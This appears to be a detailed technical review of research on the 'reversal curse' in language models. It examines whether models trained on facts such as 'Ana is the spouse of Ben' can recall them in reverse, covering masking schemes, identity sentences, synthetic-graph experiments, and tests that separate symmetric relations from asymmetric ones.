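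$$\tfrac{1}{2}Wz_{\text{Ben}} + \tfrac{1}{2}Wz_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}Wz_{\text{sp}},$$

which do not depend on Ben at all. The conclusion survives: being married to Ben gives Ana no advantage. It also survives when training includes other couples in both orders, because their sentences don't involve $Wz_{\text{Ben}}$ either. The model gives the same answer for everyone it has seen only in second place, so it can be right about at most one of them.

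Symmetry makes the inference easier for a person, but this kind of model does worse with the single word "spouse" than with "husband" and "wife". Forward training makes "husband" push towards all the husbands. "Wife" has the opposite vector, so it pushes towards all the wives, and the model at least chooses from the right group. "Spouse" always pushes towards the people who came second in training, who are the husbands. When asked for Ben's spouse, the model therefore ranks every husband, including Ben himself, above every wife.

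### Identity sentences

Ma and colleagues also show that a model can recover the missing direction without training on it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small autoregressive model, on 100 couples made by pairing real names at random, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. When the training data contained only questions such as "The husband of Ana is?", the model learned the answers but scored zero on questions such as "The wife of Ben is?". They then replaced the training data with three kinds of question.

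| Training question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Ana's husband is? | Ben | 6 |
| The wife of Ana's husband is? | Ana | 1 |
| The name of Ben is? | Ben | 1 |

Accuracy on "The wife of Ben is?" rose to nearly 50%. A similar experiment with parents and children gave about the same result.

The researchers call the second and third questions an identity bridge because each leads from a person back to the same person. One way to see why they help is to treat "Ana's husband" as a subject about which the model learns two facts: his name is Ben and his wife is Ana. The model also learns that Ben's name is Ben. Because the two subjects share a name, the model tends to predict that Ben's wife is Ana too. Similarly, a model that learns that one resident of Japan speaks Japanese may predict that another resident does too.

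The preference for a small nuclear norm gives a more exact explanation. Leave out the relation words and consider only the links between Ana and Ben, with the given name in the rows and the predicted name in the columns. Let $g$ be the link from Ben to Ana, which training never sets directly. The matrices without and with the identity sentences are, in their simplest form,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ g & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ g & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

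The nuclear norm of the first matrix is $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g = 0$, so the reverse link stays empty. The nuclear norm of the second is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, when $g = 0$, but only 2 when $g = 1$. Filling in the reverse link simplifies the second matrix by making its two rows identical. In line with this account, the results on Llama depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Accuracy rose from 12% to 55% as weight decay increased from 0.15 to 0.30, then fell at higher values.

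The wording of the identity sentences mattered a great deal. After training on plain ones such as "The name of Ana is Ana", the model failed completely on the reverse questions. About 60% of the time it copied the name in the question, answering "Ben" to "The wife of Ben is?" Accuracy also fell with name length, from close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to 10% for three-token names such as Catalina.

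Ma and colleagues point out that the added sentences contain no new information about who is married to whom. This is logically true, because the wife of Ana's husband is Ana whoever he is. But these sentences do train the model to produce "Ana" after the word "wife", which the forward questions never do. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models prefer names that have been prediction targets, and this preference may explain some of the gain. It cannot explain much of it, because a model that guessed among the 100 wives would be right 1% of the time. The experiment therefore counts against the strongest form of the order view, which holds that a model can never recall a direction absent from its training data. It does not show that the model learned a general rule, because the training data included extra sentences about every couple in the test.

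Both of their experiments use inverse pairs, and the one-layer theory suggests that the method may not carry over to "spouse". This, too, is a derivation from their model and not one of their results. Write $w(x \to y)$ for the score that a token $x$ contributes to the answer $y$. To answer "Ana" when asked for Ana's name and "Ben" when asked for Ana's spouse, the model needs

$$w(\text{Ana} \to \text{Ana}) + w(\text{name} \to \text{Ana}) > w(\text{Ana} \to \text{Ben}) + w(\text{name} \to \text{Ben}),$$

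$$w(\text{Ana} \to \text{Ben}) + w(\text{spouse} \to \text{Ben}) > w(\text{Ana} \to \text{Ana}) + w(\text{spouse} \to \text{Ana}).$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives

$$w(\text{name} \to \text{Ana}) + w(\text{spouse} \to \text{Ben}) > w(\text{name} \to \text{Ben}) + w(\text{spouse} \to \text{Ana}).$$

The same two questions about Ben give this inequality with the names exchanged, and the two inequalities contradict each other. So no choice of weights lets the one-layer model answer all four questions correctly. A deeper model can avoid the contradiction by combining the name and the relation before it scores the answers, so identity sentences might still work for "spouse" in Llama.

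### Training on both ends of the sentence

Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. A masked model sometimes sees "[mask] is married to Ben" and has to fill in Ana, so its loss does include the probability of Ana given Ben. This seems to be why the remedy works, since reverse accuracy fell to 0% when Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models this way but never masked the first name.

Masked training teaches both directions only if the masking covers whole names. BERT-style training hides a fixed share of tokens, often 15%, so it rarely hides a long name completely, and the model can guess the missing piece from the rest of the name. Kitouni and colleagues compared this with hiding a random share, anywhere from none to all of the tokens. On made-up pairs of two-token items, fixed masking gave 21% accuracy in one direction and 22% in the other, while variable masking gave 100% in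 both. An autoregressive model scored 100% in one direction and 0% in the other. Also training it on copies of the text with the tokens reversed did not help. Reversing "Ana Lopez is married to Ben Okafor" this way gives "Okafor Ben to married is Lopez Ana", which teaches the model to write Ana's name backwards. Reversing the order of the names while keeping each name intact solved the task.

A reverse query such as "Ben is married to [mask]" also puts the gap on the other side of Ben. Jeon and colleagues explain how a one-layer masked diffusion model can carry over what it has learned. When Ben is visible at position $j$ and the gap is at position $i$, Ben's contribution to the score of Ana is

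$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{\text{Ana},\text{Ben}}.$$

Here $Y_{\text{Ana},\text{Ben}}$ measures how strongly a visible Ben supports Ana as the missing name, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the share of the mask's attention that goes to Ben's position. Only the attention depends on word positions. Training on "[mask] is married to Ben" raises $Y_{\text{Ana},\text{Ben}}$ and lowers the corresponding value for every other name. A reverse query uses the same value. An autoregressive model trained on the original sentence strengthens only the link from Ana to Ben.

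The reverse query benefits as long as the gap still attends to Ben when Ben is on its other side, which depends on how the model represents position. Jeon and colleagues tested three methods by training one-layer models on ten-token sequences, with pairs in one order only. All three models scored at least 98% in the trained order. On swapped pairs, the model using ALiBi, which reduces attention with distance, scored 99.8%. The model using RoPE, the method in most current models, scored 43.1%. RoPE rotates the vectors that determine attention. The model using learned absolute positions scored only 11.5%. It adds a position vector to each word's own vector, so what it learns about Ben in one place applies less well in another. The theory predicts this ranking. A one-layer autoregressive model learned the trained order equally well but scored 0% on swapped pairs.

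This mechanism works for married couples, but it does not depend on the marriage relation. The sequences in the one-layer experiments contain no relation word, and $Y_{\text{Ana},\text{Ben}}$ would support Ana just as strongly after "Ben is the parent of" as after "Ben is married to". The mechanism is therefore a version of the association view. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover how a model learns which relations it may reverse.

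In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that LLaDA, a full-sized masked model with 8 billion parameters, first merges the wording of the relation into whichever name is visible, then looks up the fact. Masked training also doesn't have to make a model confuse the two directions. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. The model trained with variable masking answered perfectly when asked what comes before B and what comes after it.

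### Reversal failures in masked models

Even so, large masked models fail on many reversals. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "Ana's parent is Ben" and then on questions that asked for the parent. The model answered 92.00% of questions such as "Who is Ana's parent?" correctly, but only 46.73% of reverse questions such as "Who is Ben's child?" and 24.92% of those such as "Whose parent is Ben?". It named a company's chief executive 83.74% of the time, but when given the executive, it named the company less than 1% of the time.

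He and colleagues identify three causes. First, the model may fill in a name piece by piece and get it wrong, as when it produced "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. Garbled names like this accounted for 27% of the errors. Second, the training data always presents the fact in one direction. Third, nothing in the training data explains how "parent" and "child" are connected. The third cause would not apply in the same form to a symmetric relation, since "spouse" is the same word in both directions, but the first two would.

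Their training procedure suggests another cause. While the model learned the statements, for 3 passes through the data, masking could hide either name. In the question stage, which lasted 50 passes, the researchers masked only the answer. That stage trained the model to predict Ben from Ana but never Ana from Ben, much as next-token training would. A masked model gains its advantage from having to predict both names, and it can lose some of that advantage if later training requires it to predict only one.

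DiffER, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, masks whole names, adds reversed versions of 200 of the facts, and adds exercises in which the model fills in the inverse relation word. It raised accuracy on "Who is Ben's child?" from 46.73% to 49.83%, and on "Whose parent is Ben?" from 24.92% to 26.31%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably covered all 1,513 facts, including the 200 that the model had seen reversed. Memorising those 200 could have added about 7 points on the first question and 10 on the second. The actual gains were smaller, so there is little sign that the model learned from the reversed examples how to reverse the other facts.

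## Whether the obstacle is word order or ignorance of symmetry

A model trained on "Ana is the spouse of Ben" may fail to complete "Ben is the spouse of __" either because the names are reversed or because it has not learned that "spouse" is symmetric. Two studies tried to separate these causes by varying name order and relation independently. The earlier trained an existing model on real celebrities and their parents, and the later trained small models from scratch on invented people, some of whom were friends, brothers or spouses.

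### Parents and children in two orders

*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) used 1,513 child–parent pairs from Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data. The researchers trained four copies of LLaMA-7B, a pretrained autoregressive model, each on a different sentence format. If Ana is the child and Ben is her father, the formats were "Ana's father is Ben", "Ana is Ben's child", "Ben is Ana's father" and "Ben's child is Ana", with "mother" replacing "father" where it applied. The four formats thus combined each order of the names with each relation word. The researchers then asked every copy eight kinds of question, which varied the name order and relation word in the same way.

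| Training sentence | "Who is Ana's father?" | "Who is Ben's child?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana's father is Ben" | 99.67% | 6.21% |
| "Ben's child is Ana" | 1.26% | 99.27% |

These four figures don't separate the two causes, because the order and the relation word change together. Other questions change only one of them. The copy trained on "Ana's father is Ben" scored 92.47% on "Whose child is Ana?", which changes only the relation word, but only 9.72% on "Whose father is Ben?", which changes the order instead. Across all the combinations, no copy reached 10% when the order changed, and every score but two was above 92% when it stayed the same.

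Both exceptions came from the copy trained on "Ana is Ben's child". It scored 79.44% on "Who is Ana's father?" and 62.86% on "Ana's father is whom?" The researchers point out that the word "child" doesn't specify whether Ben is the father or the mother. If the data include both of Ana's parents, this copy has little basis for choosing between the two names. That is a lack of information about the fact, which is a different problem from failing to connect "father" with "child". A sentence with "spouse" would not cause this problem, since the question can use the same word.

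The relation word mattered more once the models were trained on rearranged sentences. The researchers cut each training sentence into phrases and trained new copies of the model on the phrases in their original order, in reverse order or in random order, each a third of the time. Accuracy on "Who is Ben's child?" after training on "Ana's father is Ben" rose from 6.21% to 94.91%. But the copy trained on rearrangements of "Ben's child is Ana" scored only 64.97% on "Who is Ana's father?", against 97.11% on "Whose child is Ana?", which repeats the relation word from training. Without rearrangement, both scores had been around 1%, so the effect of word order had hidden the effect of the relation word.

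Worked examples in the prompt did not help with reversal. The researchers gave LLaMA five examples that first recited a training sentence and then restated it to answer the question. The first copy still scored only 5.75% on "Who is Ben's child?" This is as expected, because reciting "Ana's father is Ben" means starting with "Ana", which is the answer to the question. The examples did help with the change from "father" to "child", raising the same copy's accuracy on "Whose child is Ana?" from 92.47% to 99.87%.

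The researchers conclude that LLaMA understands how parent and child are connected (an inverse pair that they call symmetric), and that word order is the root cause of the failure. The results are good evidence that word order can cause failures even when a model has learned how two relation words are connected. But LLaMA had already been trained on a great deal of text about families, so the results don't show how a model learns such a connection. They also don't show whether a model can learn that a relation like "friend" is its own inverse.

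### Friends, brothers and spouses from scratch

Zhu and colleagues addressed this by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on their own synthetic text. Each text describes a graph of three people, each with a job. One of three inverse pairs (father/son, husband/wife or uncle/niece) links the first person to the second, and a symmetric relation (friend, brother or spouse) links the second to the third.

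Suppose Ben is the husband of Ana, and Ana is the friend of Carla. A training graph contains both links in both directions, so it also includes "Ana is the wife of Ben" and "Carla is the friend of Ana". An evaluation graph omits those two sentences. The researchers drew the names for the two kinds of graph separately, so the missing sentences never appear anywhere else.

Zhu and colleagues turned each graph into several paragraphs, usually ten, with different wording and the sentences in random order. They used four ways to state a link between people, such as "Ana is the friend of Carla" and "Ana serves as Carla's friend", and all four put Ana first. The models trained on 2,000 or more training graphs mixed with the same 500 evaluation graphs. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people from the training graphs only.

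The rule view has a reasonable chance to succeed here, because even the smallest dataset contains 2,000 symmetric links stated in both directions. The model could apply what it learns from them to the 500 links it has seen in only one direction.

### Stated facts and implied facts

Two of the four queries described earlier make the most informative comparison because they have the same wording. After a model is trained on "Ana is the friend of Carla", answering "Who is the friend of Carla?" requires a stated fact in reverse order, while answering "Who is the friend of Ana?" requires an implied fact in the trained order.

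With 2,000 training graphs, accuracy peaked at about 50% on stated facts in reverse but rose above 95% on implied facts in the forward direction. The models did much better on questions that logically require symmetry, when the names came in the right order, than on reversed questions that don't require it. Ignorance of symmetry therefore cannot explain the failures on stated facts.

Within each order, models also scored about the same on symmetric relations as on inverse ones, and for both kinds they were far more accurate on forward questions than on reverse ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that if models failed on reversals because they didn't know how "father" and "son" are connected, they should do better with "friend", which needs no second word. The models did no better, so the researchers attribute the gap to word order. This result doesn't show whether the models know that "friend"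 is symmetric, since a model that ignored the relation words would also treat the two kinds alike.

Question wording is unlikely to be the main reason the models do better on forward questions than on reverse ones. Zhu and colleagues' examples of fine-tuning questions all have the form "Who is the friend of Ana?", but half of their test questions have the form "Ana is the friend of who?" For implied facts, the forward question has the familiar form, so familiarity could account for some of the gap. For stated facts, the reverse question has the familiar form, and the models still did much better on the forward one.

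The comparison with jobs is weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' claim that seeing both orders removes the gap. The training text gives jobs in both orders, as in "chef is the job of Ana" and "Ana works as a chef", and the models scored almost the same on forward and reverse job questions. But the forward question is "Ana's job is what?" and the reverse question is "What is the job of Ana?" Both give the person and ask for the job, so one would expect similar scores however the training sentences were arranged. The LLaMA experiment with rearranged phrases supports the claim much better, because its questions asked for the other name.

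### Order without left-to-right training

Zhu and colleagues also trained a masked diffusion model on the same kind of data, using the GPT-2 architecture but letting every word attend to the words on both sides. The model scored about the same on forward and reverse questions about stated facts, averaging roughly 4% higher on the reverse questions. This pattern held at every dataset size they tried.

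However, the researchers also changed the training text for the masked models. When a paragraph contains both "Ana is the friend of Carla" and "Carla is the friend of Ana", a masked model can use one sentence to fill a gap in the other, which leaves little need to memorize either. To prevent this, the researchers made a quarter of the text full paragraphs, a quarter single sentences, and half paragraphs with some sentences missing. The autoregressive models trained only on full paragraphs. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same mixture, particularly since an autoregressive model can also copy the second statement of a friendship from the first.

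The researchers draw only a qualitative conclusion from the diffusion model because they had not worked out a reliable way to fine-tune it. The near-equality also may not hold for larger models. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on parent–child sentences in one order, the probability it assigned to the right name on reverse queries rose steadily but stayed below the forward probability.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias of left-to-right generation, but Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments suggest that the training targets matter more. Their masked model scored 0% because it never had to predict the first name. They also trained models from scratch with different parts of the sentence hidden. Hiding the first name some of the time was enough to give some success on reversals for an autoregressive model trained to restore a masked copy of each sentence. The BERT-style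 model succeeded reliably only when training hid both names. So an autoregressive model can learn to reverse with suitable training, and attention in both directions doesn't guarantee that a model will.

A model might also fail on reverse queries because it represents Carla differently when her name appears in a question than when it has learned to produce her name as an answer. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* attributes the reversal curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of this kind. Reversing a query always swaps the name the model reads with the name it must produce, so comparing forward and reverse scores cannot rule out this explanation. Such a failure would still be one of recall and would not depend on whether the relation is symmetric.

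### Why reverse accuracy was not zero

An accuracy of 50% on reverse questions is far higher than the near-zero scores in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. The way Zhu and colleagues built their paragraphs offers simpler explanations for this than the one a defender of the rule view could give, which is that the models learned from the training graphs that facts about people come in two directions and sometimes applied this to recall.

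The sentence "Ana is the friend of Carla" always puts Ana first, but the sentences within a paragraph are in random order. A paragraph may say "Carla works as a chef" and then "Ana is the friend of Carla". Training on this paragraph makes the model more likely to produce Ana's name after Carla's, without any use of symmetry. The association view relies on this kind of incidental exposure.

A model that has learned only which three people belong together would also be expected to score about 50%. Asked for Carla's friend, it could rule out Carla and choose at random between Ben and Ana. Zhu and colleagues don't test for this, and a score near 50% could arise in other ways. They could check by counting how often a wrong answer names the third person in the graph. If nearly all wrong answers do, the models have probably learned the group but not which of its members are friends.

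Coda-Forno and colleagues ran a similar test without paragraphs. They trained models from scratch on 1,000 invented entities with 20 relations, each of which had its own inverse. They withheld only 200 of the 40,000 possible sentences, and the models saw the reverse of each one during training. Each sentence appeared separately, surrounded by a few random tokens, so no nearby text linked the names in the other order. Models trained on next-token prediction scored near 0% on the withheld sentences, even though they had seen thousands of examples of facts in both directions.

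This is strong evidence against the idea that a model will reverse new facts once it has seen enough reversible ones. It concerns inverse pairs, though, and a single symmetric word might be easier for a model to learn. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports, in contrast, that some models trained from scratch on relational data inferred unseen reverse facts. Word order is therefore a serious obstacle under ordinary next-token training, but it may not be an absolute one.

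### Whether the forward answers need symmetry

Accuracy above 95% on implied facts does not prove that the models had learned symmetry, because a model could answer "Who is the friend of Ana?" correctly just by recalling which person's name follows Ana's.

This shortcut works for every forward question about an implied fact in the evaluation graphs. The example includes the sentences "Ben is the husband of Ana" and "Ana is the friend of Carla". A model asked "Who is the wife of Ben?" can answer with the name that follows Ben's, which is Ana. A model asked "Who is the friend of Ana?" can do the same and answer "Carla". It only has to know that the question asks for a person and not a job, so it can ignore the words "wife" and "friend" and still score 100%.

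The models may still have used the relation words. In a training graph, Ana has both a husband and a friend, and the fine-tuning questions cover both. A model that ignored the relation would often confuse the two, so the models plausibly learned to use relation words for people in the training graphs. The questions about people in the evaluation graphs don't test whether they did so there.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) offers evidence on how minimal such an association can be. Researchers first had models memorise pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, with a different token for each relation. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as who someone's mother is. The models could then answer such questions about other pairs memorised with the same token. When the models had memorised the names without a token, they failed to generalise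 in this way.

A bare link between two names may therefore not be enough for a model to answer new questions about them. But the token did not need a meaning when the model memorised the pairs, since later training could supply one. In Zhu and colleagues' text, "friend" could likewise mark Ana and Carla as a pair. The model could then learn during fine-tuning to answer questions containing "friend" with the other member of the pair, without having learned from the text that friendship is symmetric.

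Forward accuracy on implied facts fell from above 95% to below 5% as the number of training graphs rose from 2,000 to 200,000, which also fits the association view. If the models were applying a rule to these facts, one might expect more examples of the rule to help.

Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the fall to the larger dataset containing many more names, which a model of fixed size has trouble remembering. The same 500 evaluation graphs make up a fifth of the smaller dataset but only a quarter of one per cent of the larger one. Accuracy on stated facts, including jobs, also fell, and making the model deeper recovered some of the loss. With 50,000 training graphs, recall of stated facts was still improving beyond 30 layers. This explanation is convincing, and it means the fall in accuracy on implied facts doesn't show that the models failed to learn the rule.

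In these experiments, as the dataset grew, the models got better at applying the relation to new people in a prompt but steadily worse at recalling people in reverse. This is a problem for the stronger version of the rule view, which predicts that learning the rule should help a model recall facts in reverse. A larger model might avoid this decline.

### New people in the prompt

To test the symmetry rule separately from memory, Zhu and colleagues used prompts about people who had not appeared in training. A typical prompt includes the fact that Alan is the spouse of Jeffrey and ends with "Jeffrey is the spouse of", which the model has to complete with Alan's full name. Because the prompt supplies the fact, the model doesn't have to recall it.

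With 2,000 training graphs, models scored close to 0% on these completions. At 5,000 graphs, accuracy was 18% for inverse pairs and 34% for symmetric relations, and at 10,000 it was 95% and 97%. Answering a full question, such as "Who is the spouse of Alan?", took more data. Accuracy on these questions began to rise sharply only above 20,000 graphs, reached about 85%, and was still increasing.

At 2,000 graphs, models that could name Ana's friend more than 95% of the time could not complete the simplest example of symmetry with new names, which makes their high scores on implied facts look less impressive. This failure fits Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that models memorise first and switch to a rule only after enough examples. If so, the models with the best scores on implied facts had not yet learned the rule.

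Both the number of graphs and the variety of wording mattered. The researchers compared models trained on 10,000 graphs, with each graph described in one, three, five or ten different paragraphs.

| Paragraphs per graph | Inverse pairs | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.50% | 18.67% |
| 3 | 30.22% | 52.00% |
| 5 | 66.61% | 89.56% |
| 10 | 95.00% | 97.00% |

Symmetric relations were clearly easier when there were few paragraphs. This could be because the model has to learn only one word instead of two, but it could also be because each symmetric word appears about twice as often in training as each inverse one. A training graph that uses "friend" has the word in two sentences, while one that uses "father" and "son" has each word in only one. The number of paragraphs affects both the amount of text and its variety, so the table doesn't show which made the difference.

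A pretrained model needed even more of this data. Zhu and colleagues took GPT-2 small, already trained on ordinary web text, and continued training it on their generated paragraphs. Before this training, it completed only 6% of the inverse prompts and 8% of the symmetric ones. Both scores stayed below 40% with 30,000 graphs and reached about 99% with 50,000. The researchers did not test whether this model could recall facts in reverse.

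### Copying the other name

A model can succeed at these completions by copying a name from the prompt. A prompt about Alan and Jeffrey contains only two people, and the unfinished sentence has just mentioned Jeffrey, so the answer is the other name. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of their prompts and don't present the results as a definitive test of whether models understand the relations.

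The training paragraphs are more demanding because, after "Ana is the friend of", a model has to choose between Ben and Carla, and copying one at random would be wrong half the time. Training therefore rewards tracking which relation links which people. The researchers could have tested whether the model learned to do this by putting three people in the prompt. For example, the prompt could state that Ben is Ana's husband and Ana is Carla's friend, then ask for Ana's friend. A model that only copies a name other than Ana's would have to guess.

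Their test with grandfathers does involve three people. If Ben is the father of Carl and Carl is the father of Dan, then Ben is the grandfather of Dan. Completion accuracy rose from near 0% with 50,000 training graphs to 47.6% with 100,000. Zhu and colleagues interpret the rise as the model starting to learn a more complex rule. But a model that picked one of the two other names at random would score 50%, so this result gives little reason to think the model had learned what "grandfather" means.

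Comparing the probability of the right name with that of a particular wrong one would reveal more than accuracy alone. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a test of this kind for fathers and sons. The prompt states a fact such as "The son of Michael is John", and the model then has to complete either the same statement or the reversed one. The score is

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{right name}) - \log p(\text{distractor}),$$

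which is positive if the model prefers the right name and negative if it prefers the distractor. The researchers compared GPT-2 with TG, a model that draws on representations of whole earlier sentences. Both improved at nearly the same rate when they only had to repeat the statement, but TG made more progress on the reversed version. Repeating a statement and reversing it are therefore partly separate skills, even when the fact is in the prompt. A similar score for "spouse" could use a third person from the same prompt as the distractor.

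### Depth and the path to an answer

Zhu and colleagues found that models need only a few layers to complete the prompts with new people. With 50,000 graphs, a one-layer model completed about 10% of them correctly and a three-layer model about 85%. Two-layer models also reached about 85% with enough data, but scored near 0% on implied facts about people from the evaluation graphs, regardless of the number of training graphs. They had apparently learned to apply a pattern to facts in the prompt, but could not store the facts they needed to apply it without them. Three layers were enough for high accuracy on stored facts in the smallest dataset.

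The researchers also tracked how the answer develops inside a 12-layer model. At each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the intermediate state and checked how highly the first part of the correct name ranked. They averaged the results over 1,800 prompts.

In models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 graphs, the correct name's rank began to rise quickly at around layer 5. By the last layer, the name ranked close to first, with a probability near 100%. In the model trained on 2,000 graphs, the name ranked below about 125th until layer 8. It then rose for a few layers, reaching a probability of about 15%, before falling sharply in the last two.

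Zhu and colleagues describe the pattern in the successful models as a sign of stable, logic-relevant representations. The measurements show that these models settle on the right name earlier, and that the less successful one loses some of its progress near the end. But the measurements track only the answer, so a model that copied the other name from the prompt could produce the same curves as one that represented "spouse" as symmetric. The curves also match performance only loosely. The answers of the model trained on 5,000 graphs improved through the middle and later layers much as in the successful models, yet it completed only 18% of the inverse prompts and 34% of the symmetric ones.

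Small differences between settings also call for caution. Zhu and colleagues ran most settings only once, because training was expensive, and for most comparisons they reported results from the number of training passes that gave the highest accuracy. Neither choice could plausibly explain the difference between 50% and 95%, or the rise from nearly 0% to 95%, but both make it harder to judge exactly where a threshold lies, or whether a gap of a few points between symmetric and inverse relations is real.

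### The missing question about fathers

The study doesn't test for overgeneration, although its data would have allowed it. "Father", "son", "uncle" and "niece" are all asymmetric, but Zhu and colleagues ask about them only through their inverses. After "Ben is the father of Carl", they ask "Who is the son of Ben?", to which "Carl" is the right answer, but not "Who is the father of Ben?", to which "Carl" would be wrong.

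A model that recalls the name that follows Ben's would answer "Carl" to both questions. The same comparison would work for new people introduced in a prompt. If the prompt says Ben is the father of Carl and continues with "Carl is the father of", a model that copies the other name will complete the sentence with "Ben".

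## Whether models tell symmetric relations from asymmetric ones

A model that reverses spouse facts correctly may be swapping the names in any sentence, so researchers also need to test it on an asymmetric relation such as parent. Zhu and colleagues left out this check, but other researchers have run versions of it.

What matters is the difference between two rates:

$$D = P(\text{swap} \mid \text{symmetric relation}) - P(\text{swap} \mid \text{asymmetric relation}),$$

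where "swap" means that the model produces or accepts the statement with the names exchanged. A model that swaps everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that never swaps anything (0 − 0). A test that uses only spouses measures the first rate, so even a perfect score on it is compatible with a *D* of zero.

The second rate matters because few relations are symmetric. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) counts only two, spouse and sibling, in DocRED, a dataset for extracting facts from documents. The paper treats all the others as asymmetric, which is too strong because a relation can be neither symmetric nor asymmetric. Still, a model that swapped names freely would make unsupported statements about almost every relation in the dataset.

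How a model can avoid swapping an asymmetric relation also depends on the test. In a recall test, the model has to produce a name, but there may be no right one, because "Ana is the parent of Ben" doesn't reveal whose parent Ben is. In a judgement test, the model sees the swapped statement, "Ben is the parent of Ana", and can reject it.

### BERT on invented relations

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) ran an early version of the check on BERT. They trained it from scratch on synthetic text, so they knew every fact in its training data. The vocabulary included 5,000 invented entities and 500 invented relations, and each fact consisted of an entity, a relation and another entity.

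The researchers used half of the relations for symmetric facts and the other half for random facts. For each symmetric fact, they paired two entities at random and generated the statement in both orders, *e r f* and *f r e*. For a tenth of these facts, they trained BERT only on *e r f*, then tested it by giving it *f r* followed by a mask.

BERT filled in the right entity 98.40% of the time. The prompt did not include the original statement, so the model had to rely on what it had stored in training. Taken alone, this result seems to support the rule view, since BERT saw many facts in both orders and supplied the missing order for the rest.

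The results for random relations undermine that reading. For a random fact *e r f*, Kassner and colleagues gave BERT *f r* followed by a mask, and it predicted *e* in close to 100% of cases. It treated all 500 relations as symmetric, so *D* was about zero.

The researchers considered this test unfair to BERT, which had never seen evidence that any relation was not symmetric. They added an equal number of new relations, using chains of the form *e r f* and *f r g*, with *e* and *g* always different, as in "Ana is the parent of Ben" and "Ben is the parent of Carla". Entities appeared on both sides of these relations, but no pair appeared in both orders. BERT memorised the training chains perfectly but recognised only 14.85% of the withheld facts as non-symmetric. It treated the rest as symmetric, although their relations had shown no symmetry in training.

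The second figure shows that BERT's first choice was the swapped name, but not how confident BERT was in it. The withheld entity *g* was random, so no rule could have led BERT to it. BERT still had to output a name for whose parent Ben is, and Ana was usually the only entity it had seen with Ben in that relation. The counter-evidence may have lowered the probability of the swapped name without raising another name's above it. Comparing the probability of "Ana" after a symmetric relation with its probability after a chained one would show whether BERT had learned anything from the chains.

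BERT may have reversed facts without learning to do so from the symmetric examples, which were stated in both orders. Like Jeon and colleagues' one-layer masked models, it may have just associated items that occur together. Training BERT on the random relations alone would test this. If it still reversed them, the symmetric examples were not needed to produce the result.

An autoregressive model would probably make the opposite error and swap neither parents nor spouses. It would pass the check on parents only because of the same behavior that makes it fail on spouses.

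### Inverse pairs

A second experiment used pairs of inverse relations, such as "parent" and "child". BERT completed 87.21% of the withheld facts correctly. But after a fact like "Ana is the parent of Ben", it could produce "Ben is the parent of Ana" and "Ana is the child of Ben" as well as the correct "Ben is the child of Ana". It had apparently learned that the two relations are linked, but not which entity comes first in each.

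Kassner and colleagues again added counter-evidence, which in the example would be facts like "Ana is the parent of Carla" and "Ben is the child of Dan". Accuracy on the withheld inverse facts fell to 17%. Before the change, BERT could succeed by naming whoever it had seen with Ben under either relation. Now there were two such people, and BERT had to keep track of who was in which position. Competition between right answers may also explain some of the drop, since BERT had learned to complete "Ben is the child of" with "Dan".

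The researchers conclude that language models easily learn that order doesn't matter, but have trouble learning that this is true of only some relations. They suggest that people start by assuming that order matters, because almost all classes of English verbs are asymmetric, and so need explicit evidence before treating a relation as symmetric. They caution that their models were no larger than BERT-base, that each corpus covered a single rule, and that the result may not hold when a model sees each relation millions of times.

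### Borders, opposites and sameness

Kassner and colleagues also tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, a similar masked model, after ordinary pretraining on natural text. For each relation, they reported results only for the more consistent model. They counted a pair of answers as consistent if it respected the logic of the relation, even when the answers were factually wrong.

| Relation | Consistent | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent |
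|---|---|---|---|
| shares borders with | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| is the opposite of | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| is the capital of / 's capital is | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| is larger / smaller than (countries) | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| is larger / smaller than (planets) | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The researchers think models probably handle "shares borders with" in both directions because they had read both statements, not because they had learned that the relation is symmetric. A Wikipedia article about a country always mentions its neighbours, so each border appears in two articles. The same explanation fits capitals, because both wordings appear online. A Google search for the exact phrase "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" found 54,800 results, and one for "indonesia's capital is jakarta" found 1,290. Neither explanation can be ruled out when the training text is natural, so the researchers used synthetic text for their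 main experiments.

The comparisons of size come closest to an asymmetric control, although the researchers present them as a test of inverses. The prompt contained both names, and the model had to choose between "larger" and "smaller". The answers for the two orders of the names contradicted each other in 99 of 153 cases for countries and 36 of 45 for planets. For example, a model chose "smaller" both for Brazil compared with Russia and for Russia compared with Brazil, as if "smaller than" were symmetric. The same kind of model handled the symmetric relation of sharing a border almost perfectly.

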